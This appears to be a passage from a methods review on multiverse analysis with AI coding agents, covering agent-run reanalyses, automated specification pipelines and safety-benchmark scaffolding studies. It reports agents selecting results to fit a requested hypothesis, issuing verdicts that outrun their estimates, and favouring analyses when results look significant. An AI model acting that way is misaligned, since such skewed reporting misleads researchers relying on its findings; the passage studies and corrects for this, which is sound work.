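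The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports and revised again. Where estimates converged, the interquartile range among agents using the same kind of measure fell by 80% to 99%, compared with about half at the corresponding stages of the human study. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio used in the top-rated reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for either measure, most of the switching should have gone one way. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents converged by copying the top-rated reports.

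The pilot tested one round of review with simple instructions, so a better procedure might have a larger effect. But agents that have seen one another's conclusions no longer provide separate evidence. A researcher who wants to know how much analysts disagree should collect the answers before any agent sees another's work.

### From estimates to a verdict

After all the models have run, an analyst still has to decide what the estimates imply about the hypothesis. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied this step using the data on immigration and support for social policy. They ran Claude Code (on Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (on GPT-5.5) 20 times each. Every run produced a plan, a set of estimates and a written verdict. A strict rule for the verdict might require a significant negative effect on at least four of the six survey questions.

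With a neutral request, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs supported the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of supportive runs rose from 2 to 18 for Claude Code and from 3 to 5 for Codex. Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The average share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Anyone who compared only the specification curves would have thought the instruction had little effect.

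Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules. Under the neutral request, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated a rule for reaching a verdict, compared with 8 under the instruction to find support. Missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation, because none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, while at least six of the eight instructed runs with a rule did. A rule therefore offers little protection if the agent writes it after learning which answer the user wants. It is safer for the researcher to write the rule and apply it separately to the agent's estimates.

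In another condition, the request stated that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimates barely changed, and supportive verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. This matches the small effect of the favourable framing in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. The evidence on human analysts is less settled. The original immigration study found no association between analysts' attitudes and their results, but a 2026 reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau did.

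The large shift in verdicts occurred in one agent, on one question and under one instruction. It shows that an agent's conclusion can fail to match its estimates, but 20 runs per condition can't show how common this is.

### Replaying an agent to detect selection

Developers have since replaced the models behind the agents in these experiments, so some of the specific preferences may be out of date. But the newer agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested on data with no real effects still produced many false positives, even though some adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run. The adjustment was not enough because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

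Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that takes advantage of the fact that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again. It works as follows:

1. Take the agent's final analysis and its p-value, *p*, and run the same code on many random subsamples of the data.
2. Separate the subsamples in which the p-value is no larger than *p* from the rest.
3. Restart the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original instructions, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Call the two rates *a*₁ (favourable subsamples) and *a*₀ (the rest).
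4. Calculate the corrected p-value, *p a*₁ / (*p a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, *a*₁ and *a*₀ cancel and the p-value stays the same. But if *p* is 0.02 and the agent chooses the analysis in 60% of the favourable subsamples and only 20% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196), or about 0.058, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought high false-positive rates down to nearly 5%.

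The method also lets researchers check what agents report about themselves. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data, it explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same specification regardless of the result.

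The correction works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often, so it is hard to use after a vague request such as "find something interesting". It also assumes that the agent's choices on smaller samples predict its choice on the full data well, and that the user did not rewrite the request after seeing results. Even when it works, it corrects only for selection based on the data, so it does not correct for a poor choice that the agent makes every time, whatever the result.

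### Why repeated runs are not independent opinions

Suppose the lab gives the 2,000 answers from the first deception experiment to 100 copies of one model, and 95 of the copies drop refusals because the model has learned to treat refusals as missing data. Those 95 copies will report that the training increased deception. Their agreement comes from one shared habit, but the lab might mistake it for near-unanimous agreement among experts.

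A simple model shows how little the extra runs can add. Let ρ be the share of the variation between analysts' estimates that comes from habits common to all runs of a model, with the rest varying independently from run to run. The average of *n* runs of one model is then about as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

fully independent analysts. If ρ is 0.3, 100 runs are worth about 3.3 independent analysts, and no number of further runs will raise that above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3. Twenty runs on each of five models would be worth about 15, provided that the models' habits were unrelated to one another.

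Different models make some of the same analytic choices. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 decisions and measured how much pairs of analyses overlapped. The typical overlap between Claude Code and Codex was 55%, higher than either agent's overlap with the human teams (38% for Claude Code and 45% for Codex). On a scale that combined several survey questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human estimates in the same direction. Using several companies' models is better than using one company's, but models trained on much of the same text may still make the same mistake.

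Running many specifications can also make an analysis look more varied than it is. Claude Code produced 1,058 models in 20 runs, about three times as many as Codex or a matching sample of 20 human teams. Yet half of its runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, and only 10% included Eastern Europe. Among the human teams, a quarter used those 13 countries and a quarter included Eastern Europe. Codex produced about as many models per run as the human teams did, and Alizadeh and colleagues describe it as matching human diversity, but two Codex models typically shared 70% of their decisions, compared with about 45% for two human models.

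Miao and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that AI agents capture much of the analytical variation among human researchers. But Balaji and colleagues point out that those agents received example specifications that varied along seven axes fixed in advance, so some of their variety came from the researchers. Bertran and colleagues, whose agents had more freedom, consider the overlap between AI and human choices an open question and warn that models may share blind spots from their training data.

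The share of AI analysts that support a hypothesis depends on the mix of models and framings, which whoever runs the study chooses, so it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Researchers can make the result easier to judge by reporting each model separately and publishing the exact prompts, as Bertran and colleagues recommend. They should also check whether agreement survives a change of model, and ask a specialist which common methods the agents left out.

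Repeated runs are more reliable for finding gaps in a written method. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the choices the team left unstated had little effect on it. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients on immigration. Working only from the description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%, but they matched the exact figures at most about 1% of the time. With the original code, both matched every coefficient except for an apparent misprint in the published table. Four decisions about constructing the sample appeared only in that code, including how to treat people who had not stated their income.

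Running many agents is a wasteful way to map the analytic choices themselves. Gao and Xiao found that much of the extra computation went into rediscovering the same choices, so they had one agent list the choices directly.

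## Using AI agents to list and run every specification

Gao and Xiao built a pipeline in which one agent lists the analytic choices, a second agent removes the bad options, and a script runs what remains. They applied it to ten published papers, with eight agent sessions for each. It produced 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 per paper. Their earlier pilot with 150 agents had needed 450 runs for a single dataset.

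### From a published paper to a grid

The pipeline starts from a replication package, the data and code that a paper's authors deposit with a journal. Each step runs in its own agent session.

1. Record the paper's main claim and the estimate behind it, by convention the first column of its main results table. A person reviews this record before the run continues.
2. Reproduce the estimate. The run stops if the result differs from the published one by more than 15%, but in all ten papers the differences were about the size of a rounding error.
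3. List every analytic choice and its plausible options, including options that look wrong. Each option has to refer to a named variable or file, so that a script can run it.
4. Rate every option as valid, questionable or invalid, using the three conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues. Then select a grid of 100 to 250 specifications and decide how to calculate the p-values.
5. Write and run the script. If a specification can't run, record the failure and do not substitute something similar.
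6. Review the code against the grid, recalculate three random specifications, and send serious errors back for correction.
7. Find out what the paper says about the most influential choices, and rerun any robustness check it describes.
8. Write the report with a script that computes every number in it.

The agents listed 1,857 options for the ten papers and rated 952 of them valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. They judged the papers' own options by the same standard as the alternatives, and in three papers they rated the headline choice invalid.

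In step 4, the agent must choose the method for calculating p-values before anyone has estimated an alternative specification. An agent that already knew the estimates could pick a method because it supported or undermined the published result. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and limited both to defensible methods. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other for evidence of no association. The first reported an association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

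No agent checks its own work, because an agent that gets a method wrong will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the code. The code reviews found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. One script's randomisation test shuffled the data in an invalid way. Another script ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, on data that contained the real effect. Both scripts would have produced plausible numbers, but the reviewing agents caught the errors before any person had looked at the code.

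### Survival and invalidation rates

Gao and Xiao count a specification as supporting a paper's conclusion if its estimate has the same sign as the published estimate and a p-value below 0.05. The *survival rate* is the percentage of specifications that meet this criterion. The *invalidation rate* of an analytic choice is the gap between the highest and lowest survival rates among its options.

In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The difference, 56 percentage points, is the invalidation rate of that choice, and it means that accepting the paper's conclusion requires accepting its definition of the outcome.

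The reduction in deception is significant in nine of the lab's 12 specifications, a survival rate of 75%. All eight specifications with the strict or broad refusal rule survive, but only one of the four with the phrase rule does, which gives the refusal rule an invalidation rate of 75 points. The rate for the choice between an AI judge and human raters is only 17 points (five of six specifications survive against four of six).

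Like any share of significant results, the survival rate depends on the sample size and on how many near-duplicate specifications the grid contains. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a finding is false, and the rate can't replace the joint test.

### Ten papers, assessed twice

All ten papers came from one management journal, and Gao and Xiao keep them anonymous. Gao and Xiao first ran the process with Anthropic's Claude models, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat all of it without seeing the Claude results.

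| Paper | Specifications | Published sign (%) | Survival rate (%) | Survival rate, second model (%) | Main source of doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 216 | 100 | 30 | 0 | Control variables measured after the treatment |
| B | 243 | 72 | 9 | 30 | Standard errors |
| C | 176 | 95 | 3 | 6 | Standard errors |
| D | 192 | 99 and 40 | 78 and 7 | 0 | A subsample that the treatment could affect |
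| E | 108 | 22 | 0 | 0 | Comparisons with units already treated |
| F | 170 | 100 and 68 | 67 and 20 | – | Form of the treatment variable in a secondary analysis |
| G | 110 | 95 | 17 | 6 | Data cleaning and standard errors |
| H | 180 | 77 | 0 | 38 | Choice of significance test |
| I | 168 | 64 | 10 | 46 | A trend that began before the treatment |
| J | 192 | 93 | 47 | 0 | An apparent effect before the treatment |

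Papers D and F each have two figures because Gao and Xiao scored two results separately. The second model's figure for D covers only the main result. For F, that model tested only the secondary result and scored it against the wrong direction, so there is no comparable figure.

In nine of the ten papers, the main result had the published sign in most specifications. Only D and F had a main result that also stayed significant in more than half of the specifications.

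Standard errors were a common reason. In Paper C, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the data described smaller units within them. If a law covers ten counties with 100 shops each, the data contain closer to ten tests of the law than 1,000. When the agents allowed for this, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. The median estimate was still about 1.2 times the published value.

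Paper J shows why a high survival rate can be misleading too. Of its 91 surviving specifications, 90 also showed an "effect" before the treatment began, which suggests that the treated and untreated groups already differed. Paper A, by contrast, had a survival rate of only 30%, but its estimate was positive in all 216 specifications. Its effect is probably real but smaller than published, since the median estimate was about half the original after the agents removed control variables that the treatment could have changed.

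The papers rarely discussed the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten also made an explicit robustness claim that their own data did not support. One reported that calculating standard errors at the treatment level made no difference, but every headline result lost significance when an agent did this.

These ten papers can't show how often published research is fragile. The journal's archive holds more than 400 packages. Gao and Xiao picked three papers while they were still building the pipeline, drew five at random from a single year, and chose two because of their topics. They also required a non-experimental design and enough material to reproduce the main estimate. They don't know how often the pipeline raises a false alarm. Measuring that would require testing it on papers whose robustness is already known.

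### Why the two models disagreed

Gao and Xiao report that the two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. The models' survival rates agree less well, differing by more than 20 percentage points in six of the nine papers with comparable figures and by 78 points for the main result of Paper D. A survival rate from one run of one model is therefore too unstable to use as a score for a paper.

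For Papers A, D and H, the disagreement came from the choice of significance test. Paper H studied a randomly assigned treatment using data from a small number of groups. The first model chose a test that redraws the random assignment, and none of the 180 specifications passed. The second model chose a bootstrap designed for small numbers of groups, and 38% of its specifications passed. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, agreed with the second on Paper H but approved none of the available tests for the main results of Papers A and D.

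Fixing the test in advance stops an agent from choosing it to suit the results, but it also removes a contested choice from the grid. If experts could defend either of two tests, a researcher can name both in advance and report a survival rate for each.

Deciding on the test in advance is also less useful if a reviewer can change its details later. The joint test for Paper A compared the real date of a policy change with 172 false dates. The code reviewer objected that the real effect contaminated most of the false dates near the real one, and the agents moved them further away. This lowered the two joint p-values from 0.09 and 0.12 to 0.035 and 0.006. The objection sounds reasonable, and Gao and Xiao disclose both versions. But the pipeline gives the code reviewer access to the results, so a reader can't rule out that the results influenced the change. It would be safer for the reviewer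 to check the test on simulated data before the real run.

### 324 finance papers

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) applied a longer version of the pipeline to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event that affects some people or firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. In one of the 13, American regulators lifted a restriction on short selling for every third stock in a large index. Dozens of papers have used that event to study outcomes as different as tax avoidance and workplace safety.

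The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers, so they rebuilt most of the datasets from commercial and public databases. They listed a median of 26 choices and 215 options per paper and estimated 62,409 specifications in total. A specification counted as supporting a paper's claim if its estimate had the same sign as the published one and a p-value below 0.10, a looser threshold than in the ten-paper study.

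| Papers that claim an effect in a particular direction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate reproduced | 42% |
| Specifications with the published sign, average | 68% |
| Specifications that support the claim, average | 25% |
| Specifications that support the claim, median paper | 15% |
| Papers with no supporting specification | 23% |

The 25% mixes two problems, sensitivity to analytic choices and failure to rebuild the original data. The agents reproduced 15 of the 18 main estimates for which they had the authors' materials, but only 39% of the rest. In 87% of the failures where they could compare sample sizes, their sample size differed from the published one by more than 1%. Among the papers they reproduced, an average of 41% of specifications supported the claim, compared with 14% for the others. The 41% is a better guide to sensitivity, but it is somewhat too high because an estimate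 had to be significant to count as reproduced.

The 68% is also weaker support than it may seem, because the agents used nearly the same data as the original researchers. If there were no real effect, about half of the estimates from fresh data would have the published sign by chance. With such similar data, even a fluke would tend to keep its sign in more than half of the specifications. A multiverse analysis shows whether a result depends on the analysis, but checking whether it was a fluke of the sample requires new data.

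Specifications supported the papers' claims less often as the agents changed more choices together. For the reproduced papers whose own specification the agents could identify, that specification supported the claim 81% of the time. The figure is below 100% mainly because the grid often used a stricter significance test than the paper. With one choice changed, 64% of specifications supported the claim, compared with 57% with two changed and 47% with three or more. Most robustness tables in published papers change one choice at a time, so they probably make results look more robust than they are.

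In 16% of the papers, a single choice could decide the result, meaning the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most 10% under another. The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more often than any other.

Overly strict ratings by the agent explain little of the low support. When Gao and Xiao restored every option that the papers had used but the agent had excluded, average support in the affected papers rose only from 23% to 26%.

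It is harder to know whether the ratings were correct, because Gao and Xiao report no comparison with the ratings of human specialists. Other agents and scripts checked the work at every stage, and people intervened mainly to restart interrupted runs and settle a few disputes about which estimate to reproduce. Each paper went through the pipeline only once, although the ten-paper study had found large differences between models. After the final code reviews, 108 serious problems, 14 of which could change estimates, remained open in 69 papers. The averages over hundreds of papers are therefore more credible than the figure for any single paper.

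### How much a grid leaves out

A grid built this way is far from exhaustive. The median finance paper had 26 analytic choices, but the median grid varied only six of them, in 192 specifications. Even with two options each, 26 choices would give about 67 million combinations. Many of these would be indefensible or redundant, so the number left out matters less than how the agent picked the six choices it varied. It had to guess which choices would matter most before it saw any estimates, and the grid's results can't show whether a choice it held fixed mattered more.

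When Gao and Xiao's agents held a choice fixed, they kept the original paper's option 83% of the time. The grids therefore test a paper's conclusion while accepting most of its decisions, which will often make the conclusion look more robust. In 40 of the 324 grids, the agent fixed a choice at an option it had rated invalid, so every specification in those grids contained a known flaw.

One way to check the fixed choices without much computation is to start from one baseline specification and change one choice at a time. With 26 choices and 215 options, trying every alternative once takes 189 extra specifications, about as many as the median grid has. The full grid can then include any choice that noticeably changes the result. This check would still miss choices that matter only in combination.

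The researcher also needs to know whether the list is complete. Both pipelines check that every listed option has a rating, but neither checks for choices missing from the list. In both studies, the agent that listed the options and the agent that rated them ran on the same model, so they may well overlook the same choices.

The second company's model gives only partial evidence about this. It agreed with the first on 221 (66%) of the 334 options that Gao and Xiao could match between the two lists. The models agreed more often about statistical methods (74%) than about what to measure and in whom (60%). But the comparison ignores options that only one model listed, so it can't show how much the lists overlap. Omitting an option can change the result. In Paper I, the first model included a control for an existing trend in every specification and found a survival rate of 10%, while the second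 model never listed that control and found 46%.

### Finding choices that nobody listed

ForkSCOPE, the software by Balaji and colleagues, works in the other direction and builds a list of choices from analyses that already exist. They used it on the football data, with 204 of the agent runs from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and scripts from 19 of the human teams. Bertran and colleagues' own list of 21 categories had missed about a third of the agents' decisions. ForkSCOPE works in three stages:

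1. A language model divides each script into lines that make an analytic decision and lines that don't, with no line left over. It then matches each decision to the sentences in the report that describe it. This exposes decisions that appear only in the code.
2. It merges different descriptions of the same option. Two descriptions match if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did.
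3. It groups the options into choices by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. An analyst can drop players with no skin-tone rating and also adjust for league, so those options belong to separate choices. Treating skin tone as a continuous scale or as two groups are alternatives, so they belong to the same one.

Scripts also check the third stage against the data. If two supposed alternatives appear together in several analyses, they probably aren't alternatives, so the software separates them.

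ForkSCOPE found 777 options for 317 choices. Most of the choices came up in only a few analyses, and only 17 were both common and seriously contested. But Bertran and colleagues' shorter codebook left out 60% of the most common choices, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. One of these was whether to search through specifications outside the code that the agent submitted.

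The common choices are more trustworthy than the total of 317. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping on identical input, the total ranged from roughly 281 to 317. When they rebuilt the list from scratch, all 40 choices that more than ten analyses had faced reappeared. Three of the paper's authors also judged samples without seeing the software's answers. Two of them agreed 82% of the time on whether two pieces of code made the same decision, about as often as two runs of the software did (85%). They also found that some of the listed choices combined two decisions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

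Listing more choices did not make the results easy to predict. On analyses the model had not seen, the 36 choices with enough data explained about 29% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis and only 8% of the variation in the size of the effect. The method of calculating standard errors was the choice most strongly associated with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, and it also often caused problems in the ten management papers.

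ForkSCOPE can find only choices that at least one analysis made. If every agent fits a straight-line trend, as all 150 did in the finance pilot, the software will miss the alternatives that most human teams used. Processing the 223 football analyses also cost $804, on top of the cost of producing them. For a new experiment, it is probably cheaper to ask several models and a human specialist for separate lists of choices and combine them.

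Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many choices are still missing, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one list contains 20 choices, another 18, and 12 appear in both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 20 choices, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the choices that exist, there are 18 / 0.6 = 30 in total. The two lists together contain 26, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because different models often overlook the same choices.

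## Applying the method to alignment and safety experiments

In late 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same model the same maths test, used the same style of prompt, and got different scores. They traced the differences to how each institute had extracted answers from the model's output and how much text it had let the model write, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 blog post. Experiments on AI models involve many such decisions, and unlike people studying hurricanes, researchers can generate new data whenever they want to try a different one.

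### Choices in an experiment on an AI model

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices, from the model version to the rule for retrying failed requests. The table shows the main ones and what a researcher needs in order to try another option.

| Choice | Examples of options | Needed to try another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorer | AI judge, keyword rule, human raters | Stored outputs |
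| Answer extraction | First or last answer letter in the response | Stored outputs |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Count as safe, count as unsafe, drop | Stored outputs |
| Benchmarks to combine | All, or all but one | Stored outputs |
| Model version | Different releases from one company | New outputs |
| Prompt wording | Neutral, or with an instruction to be careful | New outputs |
| Answer format | Multiple choice, open-ended | New outputs |
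| Scaffold (code that manages the model's calls) | One call, or several with a reviewer | New outputs |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum length, random seed | New outputs |
| Training run | Training seed, order of the examples | New training |

Choices that reuse stored outputs cost almost nothing to vary, apart from the wages of any human raters, so a researcher can often run every combination of them. New outputs typically cost cents per call, so a researcher can cover a good part of the reasonable options, although the possible wordings of a prompt are unlimited. Training runs are usually too expensive to repeat more than a few times.

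Suppose the lab with 12 specifications for its 2,000 answers also wants to try four prompt wordings and three temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). It needs a new set of 2,000 answers for each of the 12 combinations, or 24,000 answers in total. At one cent each they would cost $240, and the grid would grow to 144 specifications. If the lab also repeats the training five times, it will have 720 specifications but only five training runs, so the number of specifications is a poor measure of how well it has tested its training method.

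The five runs matter because a confidence interval based on 1,000 questions per model applies only to the two models that the lab tested. Another run of the same training might produce a model that behaves differently. Suppose the five runs reduce deception by 7.9, 5.4, 3.6, 1.2 and −1.1 points, each compared with fresh answers from the old model. The average is 3.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval across runs is about −1.0 to 7.8. The lab could have published only the second run, with a significant result in most of its 12 specifications, without knowing whether the method works.

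A random seed is not an analytic choice in the usual sense, because there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. The lab should average over seeds and include the variation between them in its standard error. If it plotted each seed as a separate specification, readers couldn't distinguish random noise from the effects of analytic choices.

The model version and the scaffold are often part of the research question. Asking whether a training method reduces deception in model A involves a different estimand from asking the same about model B, so the answers can differ without either being fragile. A lab that wants to make a claim about models in general needs to test several, but it should also report the result for each one.

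### One benchmark study, 18 specifications

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, carried out one of the most thorough applications of these methods to AI safety. The study asked whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks change when developers put it inside a scaffold. It tested six models, each with four set-ups:

- In the direct set-up, the model answers in a single call.
- In ReAct, the model can reason in steps and use three simple tools, such as a calculator.
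- In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model reviews the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

Each model answered 2,617 test items. BBQ measures whether a model relies on social stereotypes, TruthfulQA whether it repeats common misconceptions, and XSTest and OR-Bench whether it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The last set tests for sycophancy by checking whether the model picks the opinion its user expressed. The October 2026 version of the paper analyses 60,112 responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers compared with a direct call.

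| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All responses | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras listed 29 analytic choices, including six about scoring. The primary specification curve varies three choices:

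- It uses all four benchmarks, drops sycophancy, or drops XSTest and OR-Bench.
- It uses all six models, drops Claude Opus 4.6, or drops DeepSeek V3.2.
- It counts unreadable answers as unsafe or excludes them.

These make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications, all of which reuse stored outputs. A separate exploratory curve varies nine choices in 384 specifications. The original plan was for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and a permutation test with 500 shuffles, but the study used a much smaller grid and no joint test.

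### Why map-reduce lowered safety in every specification

Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 specifications, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73 (1 would mean no difference). The result was significant in every specification partly because the effect is large. The 95% confidence interval for the overall drop is 6.4 to 8.1 points, so a specification would have to change the estimate greatly to make it non-significant.

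Varying the choice of models was a demanding test, because map-reduce harmed Opus and DeepSeek most, by about 15 points each. The drop was still 5.6 points without Opus, but no analysis in the grid excluded both. The other four models dropped by about 3 points on average, and two of them, Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored slightly higher with map-reduce.

The choice of benchmarks could only have made the result look stronger. When a specification left out benchmarks, it left out either sycophancy or both XSTest and OR-Bench, and map-reduce did no harm on any of these. Based on the figures in the table, these exclusions would increase the overall drop to roughly 9 or 11 points. Leaving out TruthfulQA would have reduced it to less than 2 points, but no specification in the primary curve did that. "All 18 specifications" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because a third of the grid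 repeated the main analysis and the other two-thirds removed evidence against the finding.

The exploratory curve was less uniform. Of the 256 specifications that included map-reduce, 249 had an odds ratio below 1 and 233 (91%) were significant. Map-reduce clearly lowers the average score on this mixture of tests, but it may not do so for a given model and benchmark. On the sycophancy items, it reduced the share of independent answers by 16.8 points for Opus and increased it by 18.8 points for Llama 4, while the average change was only +0.2 points.

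### Why the multi-agent result changed

The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15 of the 18 primary specifications and lowered safety by 0.8 points overall. In the exploratory curve, however, 74.2% of the specifications showed a significant improvement.

The mix of benchmarks probably explains this. Every specification in the primary curve included BBQ, where the scaffold lowered the score by 7.6 points. Removing BBQ would turn the overall drop of 0.8 points into a gain of about 2.3. An analyst who considers BBQ a poor test of bias could defend leaving it out, and would then conclude that adding a reviewer makes models safer.

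The BBQ result combines two opposite changes. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that can be answered from the passage. The reviewer seems to have made the models more reluctant to commit to an answer.

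In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Compared with a direct call, aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ scores in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by up to 19 points. A lab that tested "adding a reviewer" with only one set of instructions would mostly be measuring the effect of those instructions. The lab could not discover this by reanalyzing its stored outputs, and would have to generate new ones with different wording.

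With a sample this large, even a trivial effect can be significant. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points would be too small to matter for either ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold. Both overall effects were significantly different from zero but reliably within that margin. A reader who saw only "15 of 18 significant" would expect an effect larger than 0.8 points.

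The number of significant results also depended on how the standard errors were calculated, which the curve held fixed. Gringras first used ordinary standard errors, which treat the direct and scaffolded answers as unrelated. But both set-ups used the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard in both. Standard errors that allow for this were smaller, so the number of significant results for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold together rose from 14 to 27 out of 36, although no estimate changed. In some of the management papers, allowing for groups had the opposite effect.

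### How the scorer can reverse a finding

The analyst, not the benchmark or the model, decides what counts as a refusal. An early version of Gringras's study used a keyword rule on XSTest and OR-Bench that looked for phrases typical of refusals. The later version used an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, as the preregistered plan had specified. The two methods agreed poorly on the same 11,622 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

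Gringras compared the two scorers on five exploratory findings, and only one, a fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, came out about the same (15.3 points by keyword, 13.7 by judge). Others did not survive:

- By keyword, DeepSeek's score on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points. According to the judge, it rose by 3.6.
- By keyword, 39.3% of the intermediate calls leaked information that the model should have withheld. The judge found leaks in 4.4%.
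- An apparent 28.6-point collapse in agreement became no change at all.

The keyword rule tended to misclassify refusals as partial compliance when the model explained its reasons at length. Scaffolds often make models write more, so the error was larger in some set-ups than in others. A scoring rule can create a difference between set-ups in this way.

These choices are easy to include in a grid, yet the primary curve used one scorer throughout. A lab that added a second AI judge might still have concluded that the choice of judge hardly mattered if it compared only Opus and Gemini, which agreed on about 95% of the responses that Gringras checked (kappa 0.86). In a much smaller check, GPT-5.2 agreed less well with Gemini's scores on the same benchmark (kappa 0.49).

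### The letter "I"

Gringras also tested some commercial agent frameworks, using a separate scoring script. On factual questions with two options, A and B, one framework appeared to score 48 points higher than another. The script looked for a single capital letter in each response, so when a response began "I can determine that...", it recorded the answer as "I". The higher-scoring framework usually produced a single letter and was unaffected, but the other wrote 765 characters on average and often triggered the bug. After Gringras restricted the search to valid letters, the gap fell to 15 points.

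Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses next to their scores, not from the specification curve. A grid could have revealed it only if it had included a second way of extracting answers, such as an AI judge that reads the whole response. The extraction rule can affect scores even when it works as intended. In the main study, reading the last answer letter in each response instead of the first raised Llama 4's BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%, because the model often discussed several options before choosing one.

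The same script also left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so none of the models ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to make every model severely biased. No choice of scorer could have fixed this, because the stored responses were answers to the wrong prompt. Reading one prompt would have exposed the problem.

### What changed between February and October

Gringras's *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes an earlier analysis of the same study, and several of its figures differ from those in the October paper.

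| Figure | February | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Drop in safety under map-reduce | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Independent answers on sycophancy items, direct call | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Safe answers on BBQ, multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers on BBQ, open-ended | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Variance explained by the benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Reliability of an overall safety score (0 to 1) | 0.000 | 0.251 |

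Most of the 2,696 excluded responses came from the wrong model. Gringras requested Gemini 3 Pro for the sycophancy items, but Gemini 2.5 Pro produced all 2,000 responses. Another 66 had prompts that belonged to other items, and the rest were empty or impossible to score.

The wrong model accounts for nearly all of the change in the sycophancy figure. In February, the six models gave independent answers 49.0%, 42.6%, 34.6%, 32.2%, 11.0% and 6.0% of the time, with "Gemini 3 Pro" at 6.0%. The average is 29.2% for all six models and 33.9% without "Gemini 3 Pro".

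The exclusions also explain the change in reliability, which measures how similarly an overall score would rank the models under different benchmarks and scaffolds. The October analysis still gives a reliability of 0.00 when the excluded responses are restored. The February post concluded that no overall safety score built from these data had any reliability, and called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". The October estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data can't show whether an overall score would be useless or quite good.

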